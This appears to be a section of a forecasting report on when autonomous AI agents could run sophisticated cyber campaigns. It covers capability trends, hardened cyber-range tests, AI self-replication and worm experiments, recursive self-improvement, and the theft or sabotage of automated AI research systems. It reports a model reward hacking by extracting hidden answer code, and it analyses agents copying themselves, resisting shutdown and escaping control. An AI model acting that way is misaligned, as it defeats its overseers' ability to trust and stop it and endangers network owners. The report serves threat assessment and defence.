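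For offensive capabilities, Ee and colleagues used the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. The report estimated the 50% horizon on cyber tasks at 1 hour 20 minutes around the middle of 2025, doubling every eight months. That leaves 7.2 doublings, or 57 months, which puts the date in the second quarter of 2030. Ee and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and say that HACCAs may become feasible between 2028 and 2030 if past rates hold.

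### The same sum with newer figures

Recent estimates of doubling times are shorter than earlier ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, lowered the estimated doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. For software, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data as of October 2026 gave a doubling time of about 129 days (4.2 months) since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. AISI also got 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024.

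METR's newest measurement is harder to use because the result depends heavily on how cheating is counted. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend. METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these figures robust.

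The table repeats the forecast with both the old and the new figures.

| Starting measurement | Time horizon | Doublings to 192 hours | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.2, December 2025 (Ee and colleagues) | 6 h 34 min | 4.9 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| AISI, mid-2025 (Ee and colleagues) | 1 h 20 min | 7.2 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 h | 4.0 | 129 days | July 2027 |
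| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 h | 4.1 | 129 days | December 2027 |
| The same, cheating runs discarded | 71 h | 1.4 | 129 days | End of 2026 |
| The same, cheating counted as success | Over 270 h | 0 | – | Already passed |
| AISI, mid-2025, new doubling time | 1 h 20 min | 7.2 | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |
| AISI, Mythos Preview, May 2026, at 80% success | At least 12 h | 4.0 or fewer | 4.7 months | Late 2027 or earlier |

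The 12 hours in the last row is the length of the longest task in AISI's set. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take people eight hours or more, so the set was too easy to find its limit. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which lowered the scores.

The new dates are mostly one to two years earlier than the old ones, but they are still rough. The 95% interval around the 11.3-hour figure runs from 5 to 40 hours, which alone puts its date anywhere from April 2027 to May 2028. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) noted in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Discussing Opus 4.6, David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Understanding AI).

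A model can also complete some tasks that are much longer than its time horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post from April 2026, quotes the research group Epoch AI on a test in which Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program without help. Epoch believed this would take a human engineer weeks, although METR puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours. Both can be true because this was one success on a task with a very clear goal, and a horizon of weeks would require success on half of all tasks of that length.

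METR has good reason to count cheating as failure, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But a model that cheats by exploiting a flaw in a computer system to get a forbidden result is doing what an intruder does. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore understate the danger for a threat model, though stealing a test's answers is usually far easier than breaking into a guarded network.

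### Steps that allow no second attempt

A 50% success rate on tasks that take a month of work may not be enough for a real campaign, even if the attacker has many targets. Test tasks usually let an agent notice a mistake and try again, but some steps in a real campaign allow only one attempt. Ee and colleagues give the examples of using an exploit against a hardened target and removing data without setting off an alarm.

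As with the seven steps of the Cyber Kill Chain, the chances of success at each step multiply. A system that succeeds 80% of the time at each of ten independent steps completes all ten about 11% of the time. At 50% per step, it completes them about 0.1% of the time. It would need a success rate of about 93% per step to complete all ten half the time. The multiplication doesn't apply to work an attacker can repeat in private, such as writing and testing code on its own computer, which makes up a large part of most operations.

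Requiring higher reliability shortens the time horizon. GPT-5.2's falls from 6 hours 34 minutes at 50% success to 55 minutes at 80%. A one-month horizon at 80% is 7.7 doublings away, which would move Ee and colleagues' date for software from late 2028 to mid-2030. With the newer doubling time of 129 days, the 80% date would be about the end of August 2028. If the curve fitted to those two success rates also held at 99%, the horizon would be roughly 35 seconds, though nobody has measured it. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and very short ones, but it expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

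The one-month target is also debatable. If the work of an OC3 operation does not split neatly between copies of a system, the longest part may take much more than 192 hours. Ee and colleagues calculate that a six-month target would need 2.6 more doublings. As long as the growth continues, that adds only about a year and a half at the old rates, or 11 months at 129 days per doubling.

### The slowest skill

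A HACCA needs every one of its essential skills at once, so its date of arrival is the latest of their separate dates:

arrival date = max(date of skill 1, date of skill 2, …)

A forecast based on software tasks or break-ins predicts the arrival of only some of the relevant abilities. Ee and colleagues list several that the tests cover poorly, including keeping secrets over a long period, coordinating many agents and changing plans when an opponent responds.

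AI capabilities can improve unevenly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion, it scored 52%, up from 51%. Two evasion scores are too few to project a trend, but they are a good reason not to assume that models will improve at evading detection as fast as they improve at breaking in.

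Detection sets back a spy with one target much more than a criminal with many, so difficulty evading it is a bigger obstacle to HACCAs as capable as intelligence agencies than to those only as capable as a ransomware gang.

### From undefended to hardened test networks

The early-2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned expert review, found that AI systems could not yet carry out a fully autonomous cyberattack. Ee and colleagues agreed in March, writing that models still struggled to plan far ahead, keep track of what they had done and recover from errors. The evidence has changed quickly since then.

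AISI tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By mid-May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

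Those networks were easy targets in that they had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company with sensitive research. It has automated protection on its computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) details the results, which came out on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models network access and a goal, but no login or further guidance. They formed hypotheses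 about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to one fast run.) RAND allows an amateur at OC1 up to $1,000 per operation, enough for five GPT-6.2 Astra runs at the median cost. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for the test, so the amateur would still need a version without them.

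Help Net Security reports other limits of the test. No people or AI systems responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had planned. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said it gives no evidence that a model could evade a good security team. However, he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could get into some British company networks on their own.

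Some of the differences make the result more worrying. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*), and the Jakarta Post reports that AISI regards the scores as a minimum for what the models can do. However, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may be consistent with AISI's result, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and AISI's network had a gap at the router and no one defending it.

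The early 2026 finding is therefore out of date for attacks on unmonitored networks. Google's discovery of exploit_agent, which attacked real websites without a person approving each step, also suggests this. A HACCA must do more than carry out such attacks. In the Zero Energy test, AISI supplied the computer, paid the bill and left the model undisturbed, so the runs tested almost none of the five tactics.

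Attackers who want a system that no provider can switch off need an open-weight model. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tasks, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap. Haigh now estimates the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

### Systems that copy themselves

Experiments on self-copying test part of the operational half, though the idea predates them. In November 2024 METR analysed what it called rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers, earns money to pay for more of them and resists shutdown. METR saw no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, but it was reasoning about future models, and its analysis is now mainly of historical interest.

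A month later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying step. They gave two open-weight models scaffolding and told each to make a working copy of itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The models already had access to their own weights and did not have to break into anything. Copying a large file and starting a program is routine work for a system administrator, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could get onto somebody else's machine.

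The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a test by Palisade Research, a security laboratory, in which agents had to break into a remote computer, install the necessary software, transfer the model weights and start a copy that could do the same again. Palisade used three targets with different weaknesses and did not tell the agents what to look for. The success rate of frontier models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In one run, an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a copy in each country.

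The 81% figure needs careful interpretation. Closed models such as Claude and GPT cannot access their own weights, so Palisade had them install a copy of Qwen instead. Those trials show that the model can carry out the steps needed to spread, but an escaped Claude would not create a second Claude this way. The target computers also had weak defences, and Palisade told the agents which ones to attack.

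Palisade also built a simulator that extends the measured speeds and success rates to an unlimited supply of similar targets. In it, Anthropic's Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which means that the number doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit. The supply of targets makes an enormous difference, as a short calculation shows:

new copies per copy = suitable machines attacked before removal × chance of success

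If each copy finds only one suitable machine before defenders remove it, an 81% success rate means each copy makes an average of 0.81 new copies. Each generation is then smaller than the last on average, and an outbreak averages about five copies, including the first. If each copy finds two suitable machines, it makes an average of 1.62 new copies and the population grows. A suitable machine must have a weakness the agent can use and a graphics processor (GPU) large enough for the model. Such machines are much rarer outside a laboratory.

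*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a prototype worm designed to reduce the need for processors. The team, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, announced it in June 2026. A worm is a program that spreads between computers without human help. WannaCry, which hit 150 countries in 2017, relied on a single flaw, so repairing that flaw stopped it. The Toronto worm contains an agent that examines each machine and works out an attack for it, using a small open-weight model that fits on one GPU. When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, that machine also does the reasoning for copies on weaker devices, such as cameras.

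Researchers released the Toronto worm in an isolated virtual network of Linux, Windows and other connected devices with common weaknesses. It reached half the network in about five days. It used no zero-days, only misconfigurations and published flaws that hadn't been patched, and it could exploit newly published flaws within hours. It spreads far more slowly than worms like WannaCry because it needs hundreds of calls to its model for every machine.

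Guan and colleagues argue that the worm reduces an attacker's cost for each additional victim to zero, since the victims supply the computing power. That holds only if some victims have suitable processors and do not notice the extra load. For safety reasons, the researchers gave the worm no means of hiding, and it left traces that ordinary network monitoring can detect. The test network was flat, meaning every machine could reach every other. The researchers call this a worst case and say that even basic division of a network into separate parts would greatly limit the spread.

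## What "self-improving" means and how much it could add to an attacker's power

Adapting and improving is the last of the five tactics that Ee and colleagues expect from a HACCA. It ranges from an agent writing itself better notes to a company replacing its model with a new one after a year of work. Either can make a defender's estimate of an attacker's skill outdated, but such changes differ in how much they cost, how soon their gains run out, and who can make them.

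The term "recursive self-improvement" has no fixed meaning either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines it as AI speeding up the development of future AI systems, and in that sense it has already begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement, which no developer has reported.

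### Scaffolding, retraining and successors

| Kind | What it needs | What limits it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime improvement: better scaffolding, tools and memory, more copies, longer reasoning | Programming skill and some extra computing power | The abilities the model already has | A developer, any attacker who can use the model, an uncontrolled agent |
| Retraining the existing weights | A copy of the weights, suitable data, and thousands of processor-hours or more | Data, and the loss of older skills | A developer, an attacker who holds the weights, an uncontrolled agent that can reach its own weights |
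| Building a successor model | Tens of millions of processor-hours, a great deal of data, expert engineers | Money, chips and the difficulty of hiding the work | A leading developer or state; the case of an uncontrolled agent is disputed |

Runtime improvement takes the fewest resources. An agent can write a new tool, save a record of what worked, or share a discovery with its other copies. Ee and colleagues think such changes are unlikely to produce an ability that the model lacks altogether, but they can bring out many abilities that ordinary tests miss. In 2025 the security company XBOW ran OpenAI's GPT-5 inside its automated penetration testing platform and reported that performance doubled, a larger gain than OpenAI found in its internal tests. XBOW sells the platform and the two companies did not run the same tests, so the exact factor is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a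 skilled attacker could get much more out of a model than its developer's tests indicate.

Doubling the success rate helps some attackers more than others. In the earlier example of an attack that costs $20 and works 5% of the time, raising the success rate to 10% halves the cost per success, from $400 to $200. For a spy with a single target and a 20% chance of being noticed after each failure, the same increase would raise the chance of ever getting in from 21% to 36%.

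These gains also have limits. Extra copies help much more with work that divides easily, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws, than with work in which each step depends on the one before, such as slowly winning one employee's trust. Longer reasoning is slow and expensive, brings diminishing gains, and may reveal an agent running on stolen computers. A faulty change to the scaffolding could also expose an operation halfway through. Ee and colleagues therefore expect many human operators to forbid an agent from altering itself during an operation and instead send out a new version they have tested on their own systems.

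Retraining can give a model new skills. The trainer shows the model further examples, or lets it practise tasks that a program can score. Breaking into a test network suits this kind of practice, since the agent either gets in or does not. Ee and colleagues estimate that retraining a moderately sized model takes thousands of processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, 5,000 hours would cost $10,000, the most RAND allows for an operation at OC2. Large efforts cost far more. xAI reportedly used about ten times as much computing power in this phase for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

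A model that learns new material can forget old skills. Retraining also requires access to the weights, so customers of a closed model can't do it, and neither can an escaped agent that still sends its requests to the developer's computers.

A successor's capabilities are not limited by those of the old model. Building a successor is also the only one of these improvements that may need a large data centre. The new model might not share the old one's goals, so an uncontrolled agent would face the same alignment problem as a human developer.

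### The feedback argument

The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people could design a better machine still. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, turns this into an equation in which the rate of progress is proportional to current ability. A slightly more general version is

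dC/dt = k × Cʳ

where C is the AI's ability at AI research, t is time and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly today's ability feeds into further progress. Lermen's equation is the case r = 1. In general, each doubling of ability takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Months until ability is 32 times higher |
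|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 |

If r is below 1, better AI speeds up research, but the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them, so ability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, the two effects balance and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and with r at 1.5 the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months. No real system can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then, when chips, electricity or good ideas run short.

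The value of r affects how long defenders can rely on a threat assessment. If r is 0.5, an assessment that stays valid for a year now would stay valid for longer in future, whereas if r is 1.5, several doublings would soon occur between annual reviews.

It is hard to read r off a graph of past progress. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing power doubles every seven months and that the efficiency of training doubles every eight. Multiplied together, these give a doubling time of

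1 ÷ (1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 3.7 months

for "effective" computing power. A field could therefore produce a steep exponential curve even if its researchers never became any cleverer or faster. The unit matters as well. Growth that is exponential in one unit is a straight line on a benchmark whose points are logarithms of that unit.

### Computing power, slow experiments and checking

Lermen's equation assumes that automated researchers overcome the practical obstacles, which critics doubt. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that makes training data for automating software work. He argued that automating the research effort alone would not drive enormous progress, because experiments and training also need chips and energy. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, called limited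 computing power the strongest objection, but he worries that capable AI might find ways to get much more out of the same chips.

Data may be another limit. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that AI systems will need information about the real world that they can't get by reasoning. Davidson thinks this matters less for AI research than for other fields, since AI companies can produce much of the relevant data themselves, including records of how their staff do research.

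Slow experiments put a ceiling on the gains from fast thinking. If AI cannot shorten a share s of the work and makes the rest a times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ a)

Suppose researchers spend 20% of a project waiting for training runs, and AI does everything else 100 times faster. The whole project goes only 4.8 times faster, and speeding up the other work even more could not push this above 5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time. The limit could rise, though, if AI designs smaller experiments that give the same information.

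Someone or something also has to check the results. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read. A developer could let other AI systems do most of the checking, but people would then know much less about what was going on. Automatic tests help only partly. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard set of tests.

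METR has also tested how well agents can improve AI training, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Spending $10,000 on human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

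METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. The agents also began from a program that people had already spent two years speeding up. The test is still a reason not to assume that a system that writes good code can keep finding new ways to improve a model.

### What researchers disagree about

Nearly all specialists accept that AI can help improve AI. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, August 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 expressed doubt at some point that the process would be "recursive", with each improvement making the next one easier.

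Much of the dispute is about where new ideas come from. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match the work of human researchers. Sceptics thought a further breakthrough was necessary, for instance in memory, creativity or the ability to tell a true hypothesis from a false one. It is hard to train a model to have great ideas because there is no answer key for which ideas will turn out well.

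Belief in rapid progress was stronger inside the leading companies than in universities. Field's interviewees suggested that believers are more likely to join the companies, that staff there have seen models exceed expectations first-hand, and that the companies have investors to impress. The second explanation makes company researchers' confidence some evidence for rapid progress, but the other two are reasons to discount it.

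They also disagreed about who would get to use models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, only four expected companies to release such models as public products. Most expected companies to keep the models, or at least the strongest versions, largely for themselves.

### How much faster AI research is going

The best outside measurement comes from METR, which examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic for about 11 weeks from August to October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

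METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the effects of the different causes are additive, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Most of that help still came from models assisting human researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

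Staff gave much higher estimates, saying in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions.

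Outsiders cannot fully check the assessment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

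METR also pointed out that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gains, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

A doubled pace is not enough to determine r, because feedback would produce it, but so could a tool that speeds up research once and then adds nothing more. Progress has accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures fitted a trend two to three times faster once models began to reason at length before answering, while the fourth showed no acceleration.

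OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may simply have learned which tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

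These percentages allow a rough comparison with the time horizons that METR measures. If one treats the tasks as three and six hours long and fits METR's curve to them, the result is:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success | About 54 minutes | About 2 h 20 min |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but it is far below the 11.3 hours that METR measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 80% horizon barely moved, though it is less certain because it is much shorter than the tasks used to estimate it. That result agrees with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that OpenAI's agents became reliable at real work much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. This suggests that recent gains help attackers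 most where failed attempts have few consequences.

OpenAI also asked who had the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the staff responsible for pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work the agents presented as finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

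Another sign of acceleration is the faster fall in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's newest models. METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

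The factor of seven partly reflects a slow starting period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. He also mentions a worry that the curve may be partly an artefact of a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, though he doubts it.

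OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. That differs from METR's estimate for Anthropic, but the two figures concern different companies and measures. Together they make it likely that AI is now speeding up AI research substantially, but they are much weaker evidence that the process would continue without people.

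### Could an uncontrolled system train a better successor?

All of these gains happened inside companies with enormous data centres. Ee and colleagues judged it implausible that an uncontrolled system could train a more capable successor on its own. They put the cost of a leading model at $100 million to $1 billion. Computing alone cost an estimated $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both now old models.

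At the assumed price of $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million processor-hours, enough to run about 23,000 processors for 90 days. That is far more than an escaped agent could easily rent unnoticed.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, however. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues,

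cost after n years = cost today ÷ 6ⁿ

| Years from now | Cost of the same result | Processors needed for 90 days | RAND level whose budget covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | About 23,000 | OC5 |
| 1 | $17 million | About 3,900 | OC5 |
| 2 | $2.8 million | About 640 | OC4 |
| 3 | $460,000 | About 110 | OC3 |

Some thieves, such as those who robbed Binance, could already pay the full price, but they would find it harder to get the processors and the expertise.

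In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave further reason to question high cost estimates. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model abilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million processor-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. That is close to the bottom of Ee and colleagues' range, and many of the models must have cost less.

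But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers run many experiments to choose the methods for a training run, and an outsider would have to repeat those experiments or learn the results some other way. Anthropic withheld the causes of its acceleration from METR's public report for this reason. Attackers therefore benefit from the sixfold yearly gain only to the extent that the methods become public or leak.

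After two years of falling prices, $2.8 million buys the same model, but an uncontrolled system that already runs on that model gains nothing from a second one. A successor with ten times as much effective training would cost $1 billion today and about $28 million in two years. By then the system could probably download a much better open-weight model for free, if companies still release such models and they stay only months behind the best closed ones.

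So Ee and colleagues' conclusion seems right for the near future, although cost is becoming a weaker reason for it. An uncontrolled system would usually do better to take somebody else's new model, retrain it and improve the scaffolding. Ee and colleagues also think that breaking into a developer's research systems would be more practical for such a system than building rival ones.

### Defenders improve too

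Developers can use almost every cheap method that an attacker can, and they have more chips, more data and better models to start from. Ee and colleagues therefore think an uncontrolled system could reach highly destructive abilities before the companies do only under certain conditions, above all if the companies slow down or pause. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. A slowdown could narrow the companies' lead, but it would also give defenders time to repair their systems, and governments would probably watch more closely for anyone trying to catch up.

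If frontier AI progress doubles in speed and open-weight models stay six months behind, the gap in ability between them doubles. This helps defenders who have access to the newest models but hurts those who are slow to adopt them. If a regional hospital takes a year to adopt new security software, an attacker with a six-month-old model is six months ahead of it, and that lead now gives the attacker twice the advantage in ability.

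## Theft, sabotage and misuse of the systems that build AI

Ee and colleagues think an uncontrolled AI system would find it more practical to break into a developer's research systems than to build rival ones. A state or a criminal group might reach the same conclusion. A developer that automates its research uses agents to propose experiments, write training code, produce data and judge the results. A thief who steals this whole system gains a way to make better AI, and a saboteur who tampers with it may affect every model it later produces.

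### What there is to attack

| Asset | What a thief gains | What a saboteur could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the research models | A copy to run and retrain | Swap in an altered version |
| Research methods and code | Results of experiments that would be expensive to repeat | Falsify results so that the company pursues bad ideas |
| Training data | Material for training a rival model | Plant examples that teach harmful behaviour |
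| Tests that decide what counts as improvement | Knowledge of what the company looks for | Make a bad model pass |
| Computing power | Free use of expensive processors | Slow the research or stop it |
| Agents' passwords and keys | Access to whatever the agents can reach | Make changes in an agent's name |

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose members include security engineers from leading AI companies, is writing a security standard for developers that are close to fully automating their research. In the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues also count a model's outputs as an asset, because a rival with enough of them can train an imitation of the model.

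Model weights and research secrets need different kinds of protection. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, so defenders have a chance to notice them being copied out, but a valuable research idea may fit in a single message. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a 2025 set of predictions, therefore rates the protection of each separately. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that companies pay too little attention to tampering. Companies have a reason to prevent outages, which cost them money immediately, and RAND's work has drawn some attention to theft, but no comparable framework exists for keeping models free of secret changes.

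### The attacker the SL5 Task Force assumes

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker at level OC5 on RAND's scale, which means an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The experts know techniques years ahead of anything public, and their state has spent decades building the infrastructure and access they use. They can recruit employees, corrupt suppliers, enter buildings, attack networks and feed hostile material to the AI.

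Over three years, $1 billion is about $333,000 per expert per year, so salaries and tools could use up most of it. The budget covers gaining access, and running whatever the attackers steal would be a separate expense.

The Task Force chose such a strong attacker because automated research changes what a model is worth. A company may eventually earn more from a model's research than from selling access to it, and a rival state would then have good reason to steal the model or stop the company from using it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. Their top priority was deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies, but Irregular could not sell deterrence,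 which is a job for governments.

The assumed attacker is an upper limit, and the evidence for its abilities is thin, since RAND's experts agreed least about the most capable attackers. The Task Force wants companies to be able to withstand such an operation by 2028 or 2029, while OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says automated AI research will probably arrive before that level of security does.

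### Is a stolen self-improving system worse than a stolen fixed one?

Someone who steals a fixed model gets only the capabilities it has when stolen. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) argues that a stolen research system would be more dangerous because it could keep improving, perhaps for months or years before it became a serious threat. This argument assumes that the thief can run the system and remove its safeguards, and that the system can still improve after the theft.

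The assumption about safeguards has the strongest support. RAND concluded that someone who stole a model's weights could misuse them almost without restraint. But this is equally true of a model that does not improve itself, so it cannot explain why the theft of a self-improving model would be worse.

Running a stolen system is hard because the weights are only one part of it. The thief also has to steal or rewrite the scaffolding, training code and tests, and make them all work on different computers. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a thief might not need a skilled workforce, since the stolen AI would do the research. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 suggest that this was not yet true. Its agents still failed at most jobs that involved launching training runs or writing the code that serves models, and a thief would face both kinds of job almost immediately. The agents also had OpenAI's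 engineers to correct them.

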